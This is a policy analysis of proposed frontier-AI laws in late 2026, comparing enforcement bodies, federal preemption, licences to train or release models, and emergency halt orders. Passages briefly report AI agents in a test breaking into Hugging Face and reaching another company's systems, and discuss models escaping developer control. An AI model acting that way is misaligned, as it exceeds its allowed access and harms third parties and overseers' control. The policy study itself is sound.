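| CAISI | Tests models and writes guidance | Can't penalize anyone; Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million for 2024 |
| EU AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models | Over 125 staff in 2025, spread over the whole AI Act and other AI policy |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Receives incident reports and internal-use summaries | Mainly a disaster agency; SB 53 gives it no power to demand documents |
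| California's attorney general | Investigates and sues | Has subpoenas and a large legal staff, but also enforces most other state law |
| New York's AI office | Keeps the register and receives reports | Developers pay for it; first full-time hire in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act under secretary, July text | Would write rules, license verifiers and receive reports | No money in the bill and no investigative power |

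An enforcer must sometimes show that a developer's own test was wrong, which takes people who can build a better one. The UK's AISI, which has no enforcement powers, had about £66 million a year in 2025 and still needed five months to build a single cyber range. None of the bodies in the table clearly has both comparable technical resources and the power to punish. CAISI has the American government's testers but cannot impose fines, while the attorneys general can seek fines but lack testers.

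CAISI's position is also unsettled. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how recent changes in leadership and staff have affected the center's capacity and independence.

Critics of the July FRONTIER text have focused on the new under secretary. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official without Senate confirmation or a fixed term, and the bill set aside no money for the official's work. The under secretary also could not subpoena records after an incident. If a developer reported an escape in three sentences, the office could ask for more detail but could not compel an answer.

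The missing investigative power is a more serious defect than the missing funding, since Congress often creates an office in one law and pays for it in a later spending bill. Licensed verifiers would have access to company records at any time, but only at very large developers. For other developers, the Justice Department might have to sue before it could force them to hand over evidence, and it would need some evidence to sue.

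New York's levy on registered developers is worth copying. The office doesn't depend on a yearly vote for its money, and no company can withdraw its share because it dislikes an investigation. But even with this funding, the office won't have the experts it needs immediately. Anderljung and colleagues praised TechCongress, a programme that places technologists with members of Congress, but thought it unlikely to be enough.

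### From a federal ceiling to a federal floor

If states and the federal government both regulate frontier developers, somebody must decide whose rules prevail. A federal *ceiling* stops states from requiring more than the federal law does. A federal *floor* sets a minimum and lets states go further. Washington has moved from trying to clear away state AI laws to proposing a floor, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts:

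- **1 July 2025:** The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **11 December 2025:** President Trump orders a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and bars states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money.
- **20 March 2026:** The White House asks Congress for a national standard that would burden companies as little as possible.
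- **23 July 2026:** The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports.
- **19 November 2026:** Trahan's revised summary would leave more protective state laws in force.

The June draft included a three-year ban on state rules for developing AI models but left states free to regulate how people use the models. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview had persuaded her to back the bill.

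Trahan's side immediately objected to displacing state laws. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would be a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts. In September, a coalition including both groups asked the Senate for a strong federal floor in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation. Trahan changed the clause about two weeks after the November elections gave Democrats control of the House, when she needed fewer Republican votes there.

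The July preemption clause was narrower than the June one but badly drafted. It prohibited only "new substantive obligations", yet the Office of Rep. Trahan wrote that it was aimed at the existing laws of California, New York and Illinois. The clause also did not make preemption depend on the federal duties remaining in force, so if a court had struck down the bill's disclosure rules under the First Amendment, states might still have been unable to enforce their own.

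### Who should enforce the rules

The first argument for federal control is that complying with many state laws is a burden. Ball, who has drafted a preemption statute, argues that differing state rules on training and release discourage innovation, fragment safety practices and hurt start-ups and open-source projects most. His draft would leave regulation of how people use AI to the states and would preserve ordinary lawsuits. Federal officials can also handle classified information about foreign attacks and recruit scarce specialists once instead of state by state.

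The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. These figures cover AI laws of every kind. Only three states regulate frontier developers' safety practices, and their laws share a compute threshold and a definition of a critical safety incident. A start-up that trains no frontier model has no obligations under any of them. The argument against a patchwork of state laws is therefore much stronger for AI law in general than for frontier safety.

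The states' best argument is that they have acted when the federal government didn't. In 1998 a large tobacco bill failed in the US Senate, and five months later 46 states reached a settlement worth about $206 billion over 25 years with the biggest cigarette companies. California's frontier AI law was in force before members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act. State attorneys general also don't answer to the president, so they can continue a case that a new administration would rather drop. But many of them hope to become governor, so they may prefer cases that attract attention.

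Congress can write the rules and let states help enforce them. State attorneys general already enforce the federal law on children's online privacy alongside the Federal Trade Commission. The June draft and the July bill both let states enforce federal duties in court. This arrangement largely answers the complaint about a patchwork, because there is one set of duties, and it keeps a second enforcer in case the federal one does nothing. But states can't add a duty that Congress overlooked, such as reporting the theft of a model that has injured nobody.

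A federal floor lets states fill such gaps, but industry may see little advantage in it over the present situation. Developers can usually comply with several laws by following the strictest, for example by reporting every incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. But a company that missed a report could owe fines to California, New York and the federal government for the same mistake. Congress could keep the floor and have courts deduct from each fine what the developer has already paid for the same conduct.

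## Licences and orders to halt a model

A fine punishes a company for releasing a dangerous model but leaves the model in use. To prevent a release, or to end one quickly, a government needs power over the model itself. It can require developers to get permission in advance, or it can let them proceed without permission but order them to halt a particular model if a danger appears.

### Who has to prove what

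People use "licensing" for several kinds of permission, and sometimes for emergency powers as well. These arrangements differ most in who bears the burden of proof and what happens if officials do nothing.

| Instrument | When it applies | Who has to prove what | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to release | When a model is finished | Developer: the model meets the safety standards | The model stays unreleased |
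| Licence to train | Before training | Developer: its security and plans are adequate | Training doesn't start |
| Company licence | Before a company enters the business, then continuously | Company: it is fit to develop frontier models. To revoke the licence, the regulator normally has to prove a breach | A newcomer waits; a licensed company carries on |
| Emergency order | At any time | Government: the model poses an imminent danger | The model stays in use |

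A licence to train a model can't depend on tests of the model, because it doesn't exist yet. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that applicants might have to show that they protect their models from theft, keep a register of risks and incidents, and assess the risks before each new training run. They thought requiring a licence only for release might not be enough, partly because some models will never go on sale. For example, a company could use a model privately to develop inventions and sell only the inventions.

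The burden of proof decides the outcome when the evidence is unclear. Suppose experts' estimates of the chance that a model would help someone start an epidemic range from 0.1% to 1%. The developer can't prove that the model is safe, and the government can't prove that it is dangerous. The developer then can't release the model if the law requires a licence, but can sell it if the law provides only for emergency orders.

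A deadline for objections can shift the burden from the company to the regulator. Until 1962, an American company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly sending the application back as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. After the drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress made companies wait for approval. OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules would give the government less power than even the old drug law did. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, whatever the evaluation found.

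### Medicines, aircraft and banks

Supporters of licensing usually argue by analogy with other dangerous industries. Anderljung and colleagues compared a licence to release a model with the approval of medicines, which companies can sell only after proper testing. In both cases the test comes before the public is exposed. But a drug trial tests a fixed substance on patients who want to get better, whereas a model has many uses, some of its users are hostile, and its abilities can grow after approval when someone connects it to new tools. Trials also rely on counting harms among a few thousand patients, a method that cannot be used for catastrophes.

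As a precedent for a licence to train, they pointed to experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate even for test flights and must operate under restrictions such as keeping away from crowded areas. As with frontier AI, the research itself is dangerous. However, a test aircraft that fails can hit only what is beneath it, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test reached another company's systems over the internet.

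In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei proposed modelling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with compulsory technical testing. Aviation regulators can rely on well-understood physics and decades of accident investigations, which AI regulators lack. Even so, the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months. The reliability of an approval depends on how well the regulator understands the product, and a licensing system still needs an emergency power to halt products it approved by mistake.

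Banking is the usual precedent for a company licence. Supervisors check a bank's managers and finances before it opens, keep watching it, and can withdraw its licence. But a bank's losses are financial, so it can hold capital to absorb them, and if it fails, the authorities can often sell it to another bank over a weekend. A developer's capital couldn't undo an epidemic that its model helped cause, and transferring a dangerous model to a rival doesn't make it safe. Withdrawing a developer's licence would also stop its harmless models, so a regulator would hesitate to do it over one dangerous model.

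### The argument for asking first

The economist Steven Shavell compared liability lawsuits with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He found that regulation has the advantage when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might do, or might escape being sued for it. When companies know more about their risks than officials do, liability is the better tool. It also costs less to run, because courts act only after someone is hurt. Shavell concluded that it often makes sense to use both.

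Applied to frontier models, his comparison gives the first two premises of an argument for licences to release:

1. A model could do more harm than its developer can pay for.
2. Some victims could not sue successfully, because they could not show which model was responsible.
3. A release can be irreversible.
4. A review would catch at least some dangerous models.
5. Catching them is worth the delay and the mistakes.
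6. So developers should need permission before release.

Premise 1 is true of any model that could cause a catastrophe, and Premise 2 is plausible. When Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, it did not know whose model was responsible, and it might never have found out if OpenAI had not come forward.

However, these two premises support safety rules of any kind. A speed limit also applies before anyone is hurt, but drivers don't need permission for each journey. The case for requiring permission depends on premise 3, because a penalty can't undo an irreversible release. A release is clearly irreversible when a developer publishes a model's weights, but only partly so when the developer runs the model on its own computers. The developer can then switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 for every user in June, although this does not repair damage already done. The argument is therefore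 much stronger for requiring a licence to publish weights than for requiring one to offer a chatbot.

Whether premise 4 holds depends on the risk. The UK's AISI has shown that a government body can measure hacking ability before release, but biology tests are a weaker guide to what a novice could do in a laboratory, and there is no agreed test for loss of control. Shavell's point about knowledge therefore still favours the developer for most risks. His point about running costs has less force because there are few frontier models to review.

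### A rough calculation

Premise 5 is a claim about costs and benefits, and a simple test shows what it requires. Permission pays when

chance the model is dangerous × chance the review catches it × harm > cost of the delay.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model would cause $100 billion of harm, and a review would catch half of such models. The review then prevents 1% × 50% × $100 billion = $0.5 billion of harm on average. If the review takes two months and each month's delay costs the developer and its customers $200 million, the cost is $0.4 billion. The benefit of requiring permission slightly exceeds the cost, but a small change in any of these guesses can reverse the result.

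| Assumption changed | Harm prevented | Cost of delay | Does permission pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.5 billion | $0.4 billion | Yes |
| Chance of danger is 0.5% | $0.25 billion | $0.4 billion | No |
| Review catches 20% | $0.2 billion | $0.4 billion | No |
| Review takes three months | $0.5 billion | $0.6 billion | No |
| Harm is $1 trillion | $5 billion | $0.4 billion | Yes, easily |

With the other figures unchanged, the answer changes when the chance of danger falls below 0.8%, and no existing test can measure that chance nearly so precisely. People will favour licences if they expect harms in the trillions, almost regardless of the other numbers, and oppose them if they think such harms are fanciful.

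The test also leaves out safe models that the review wrongly blocks. Suppose it blocks 5% of them, and each would have brought $4 billion of benefits. That raises the average cost by about $0.2 billion, to $0.6 billion, and requiring permission is no longer worthwhile. Officials have little reason to count this cost, because the public would blame them for approving a model that caused a disaster, but hardly anyone would notice if they blocked a useful one.

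Emergency orders pass the same test much more easily. If they stopped only one dangerous model in ten before it did harm, they would still prevent an average of $100 million of harm per model. If the government wrongly halted one model in 50 for 45 days, at a cost of $300 million each time, the average cost would be only $6 million per model.

A government that already has emergency powers should count only the additional harm that a licence would prevent. If a review would catch the tenth of dangerous models that those powers would catch, plus another 40%, the extra benefit is $0.4 billion, equal to the cost of the delay. A developer can reduce that cost by letting officials test the model while its own staff are still testing it.

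### Federal reviews since June 2026

The US government already reviews some models before release, without a licensing law. The June 2026 executive order set up voluntary reviews by federal agencies, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the order to require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

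Within weeks, companies had reason to doubt that the reviews were optional. The government had used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. At the end of July, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that officials were close to settling the procedure. It was still unclear how a review would work, which models counted as frontier models, and whether the scheme was truly voluntary.

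A company can legally decline a voluntary review, but it may treat a request as an instruction because the government is a large customer and can restrict its exports. Officials then have much of the power of a licensing authority without its legal limits. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House in June as sceptical of strict requirements on companies, yet the White House's action against Fable that month was more drastic than anything the state laws allow.

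### Approval, veto or emergency order

The three bills now in Congress would all let the government block dangerous models, but at different points.

| Design | Before release | How the government stops a model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current federal reviews | Voluntary review | Requests, or other laws such as export controls | White House and agencies |
| MONITOR Act | Approval required | Refuses approval | Government |
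| SAFE AI Act draft | Government tests, also before internal use | Blocks the release or issues an emergency order | Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | No approval | Emergency order | Commerce Secretary, subject to a hearing and court review |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Outside evaluation, no approval | Asks a court for an order | Federal judge |

Only Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a full licence to release a model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does, with private verification organizations doing the assessments. In September, Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that unenforceable voluntary commitments would not be enough, and compared AI with social media, which he thinks Congress wrongly left to regulate itself.

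The record in the states suggests that such a bill would struggle to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study covering events up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had become law. But the study ends before the Hugging Face break-in, which changed the politics of AI regulation.

Under the SAFE AI Act draft, government evaluators would test each model against government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Because the tests would come before internal use, they could cover a research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. A licence to release would not cover such a model. Hashim and colleagues add that CAISI could require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and limits on capability growth, which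 would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, its 18-month wait would delay most of this until July 2028. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model but would have to rely on voluntary tests, incident reports and news stories to decide which one. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office says the emergency power is limited to "a serious and immediate danger" and promises due process for developers.

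### How a FRONTIER order would work

The July text of the FRONTIER Act sets out an emergency power in the most detail. A LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, calls the Act "a visibility bill at heart", but one with "a big stick attached". According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model in two steps:

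- **Provisional order:** The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order expires after 45 days.
- **Final order:** The Secretary makes a written finding. The order expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.

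Each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to the federal district court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order. Disobeying an order would bring the bill's heaviest fines.

The two periods together last 135 days, or about four and a half months. That is slightly longer than open-weight models have taken on average to catch up with closed ones this year. By the time a final order ends, a foreign company may therefore have published a model of similar general ability, and the Secretary would find it harder to argue that the American one still added to the danger.

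Under the bill, the order in the Fable 5 case would have had to explain the government's security concern, which Anthropic says the June letter did not do. The bill also counts a model's help with a weapon towards catastrophic risk only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available", so Anthropic might have defeated the order at the hearing with its evidence that weaker models could do the same work.

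But the bill might not have prevented the June order. The orders it authorizes would be the only way for any federal body to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign nationals, could argue that the rule did not apply.

The word "imminent" also excludes some serious dangers. A developer might gradually hand over its safety research to a model that nobody fully understands, without disaster being imminent at any point. An emergency order is badly suited to that danger, and ordinary safety standards or a licence to train would work better.

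Other proposals would give the power to different officials. A bipartisan bill from Representative Ted Lieu would require companies to build in a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu cited the government's actions against OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and the Hugging Face break-in, according to an article posted by his office. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would let the government block models, impose a duty of care on developers, and override state AI laws.

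An order to halt a model works only if the developer can obey it, a practical problem that Lieu's bill addresses and the others can overlook. A company may have copies of a model running in several data centres, on its customers' private servers and inside its own research tools. If it has published the weights, it cannot shut down copies that others have downloaded.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

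Anthropic has asked for stronger federal rules than most of its rivals have, so its draft bill surprised many of its allies. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that the government needs the power to "block or deter" releases that carry a serious chance of catastrophe, but it also warned against overly broad powers. The draft that Politico published in October put far more weight on that warning.

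*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out the conditions for blocking a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. These thresholds are close to those in existing laws and bills.

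The procedure is much more demanding because the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for an order instead of issuing one itself. It would also have to make its own detailed case, whatever the outside evaluators had found. According to Hashim, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

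No other federal agency or official could suspend a model, and state legislatures and courts could not suspend one on the grounds of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for the evaluators or define what makes a model safe. Nat Purser of AVERI said that a law displacing state safety rules should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time". In June, Quartz (2026) had reported that Anthropic thought state rules should stay unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposal.

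Hashim also thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, and noted that it dealt with models escaping containment and with automated AI research. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

Anthropic had a good reason to want a judge involved, since the government had shut down two of its models without explaining why. A judge with a lifetime appointment is also harder to pressure than an official the president can dismiss. But judges aren't experts in AI, and a detailed case takes time to prepare, which is a serious defect in a procedure for imminent dangers. To fix this, Congress could keep the judge but let the Commerce Department halt a model for a week or two while the court considers the case, and tell the court to weigh the harm on both sides.

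### Amodei's November plan

A month after the leak, Amodei proposed tougher legislation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would make risk assessments and outside testing compulsory, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. In June he had compared models to aircraft that need testing before they carry passengers, but by November he wanted the government to be able to intervene before a model was built. He still opposed a general pause.

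His proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one differs from a licence because it ends automatically, without anyone having to prove anything. That protects developers from a regulator who delays them for political reasons. It also means that a dangerous model gets the same wait as a safe one, unless officials have a separate power to extend it. A review could take place during the wait, so it would add little delay to the developer's research.

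### Incumbents and political favourites

Critics have long suspected that large companies support licensing to keep out competitors. Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. The next month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that licences would concentrate AI in a few companies and become hard to enforce as training got cheaper. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a similar charge in 2026, calling Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

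Licensing could entrench established developers even if the companies are sincere. An established developer can keep selling its previous model while it waits for a licence, but a newcomer may have no other product. If the newcomer spends $50 million a month on staff and computers, a four-month review costs it $200 million before it earns anything. High thresholds and subsidies would ease the problem, but a fixed deadline for reviews would probably help a newcomer more, because investors could plan for it. Schiff, whose bill would create a licence, has warned that legislation should not lock in monopolies.

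Narayanan and Kapoor's point about enforcement is strongest over the long run, since licensing can't keep a capability rare once thousands of groups can afford to train a model that has it. Until then, licensing can give defenders more time.

Licensing also lets officials reward friends and punish enemies. A president's appointee could approve a supporter's model in a week and delay a critic's, or hint that a chatbot should be more polite about the government. An official could harm a company just by not acting on its application. Emergency orders are less open to this abuse because the Secretary would have to publish a reason and defend it in court.

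American courts can order an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably, but such cases are slow. If the law automatically approves any model whose review is late, officials can't hold a model back by stalling, but an overworked office will let dangerous models through. It would be better to send late cases to an independent panel that has to decide within a few days. None of these designs fully prevents abuse, since a government that controls the reviewers can influence their findings.

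### Slow reviews and foreign rivals

The FDA aims to finish a standard review within ten months of accepting an application. In 2026 Anthropic began selling a model of the same class as Mythos Preview nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, so a ten-month review would mostly cover models that developers had already replaced. Officials would also have to decide which updates needed a new licence, because developers change their models far more often than drug companies change their drugs.

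A regulator can review faster if it has more staff. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. The Government Accountability Office found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. An AI regulator would also have far fewer models to review than the FDA has drugs. Kumar and Manning forecast about 15 models a year close to the largest training run. If the law covered only those models and each review took two months, officials would be reviewing two or three at a time.

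That is feasible, but CAISI is not yet equipped for it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) put CAISI's funding in June at $15 million a year, and the discussion draft would have raised it to $100 million. An underfunded reviewer would have to choose between long delays and superficial checks.

Foreign competition is a stronger objection to requiring a licence to train a model than to requiring one to release it. An American developer waiting for a release licence can still use its new model for research, so the wait delays sales more than progress. The wait may also slow foreign rivals, who could not begin to copy the model by distillation until it was on sale. But while a developer waits for a licence to train, foreign companies that need no licence can catch up.

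Foreign models also reduce the harm that a licence prevents. In the earlier calculation, if a comparable foreign model soon appeared and caused half of the $100 billion of harm anyway, blocking the American model would prevent only $0.25 billion of harm on average, less than the cost of the delay. An agreement with China would change this, but none exists. American officials could still examine foreign models before letting cloud providers host them, but this would affect ordinary customers more than determined attackers.

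### When a licence would be justified

Anderljung and colleagues would require licences only for the most dangerous activities, when there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation appear inadequate. They also wanted the groundwork in place first, including standards, reliable tests, a way to keep both up to date, and a regulator with enough experts. They feared that licensing without these could fix immature practices in law and even hold back safety research.

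By December 2026, hacking comes closest to meeting these conditions, because the danger is well documented and government testers can measure it before release.

It is harder to say whether other kinds of regulation have failed, because California's law is less than a year old and New York's and Illinois's have not taken effect. But none of the three allows anyone to stop a release, so a developer could comply fully and still publish the weights of a dangerous model, as long as it described the risks accurately. The strongest case today is therefore for a narrow licence, required only to publish the weights of models above a stated level of hacking ability. A licence to train would require predicting how dangerous a model will be before it exists, which nobody knows how to do.

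Congress could also set up tests before deciding whether to require a licence. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would have created a federal testing programme and then required a plan for standards, certification and licensing based on its results, according to the text on Congress.wiki. This sequence fits the 2023 conditions well. But Congress has not yet passed a law to set up the tests, and it might have to pass a second law before anyone needed a licence.
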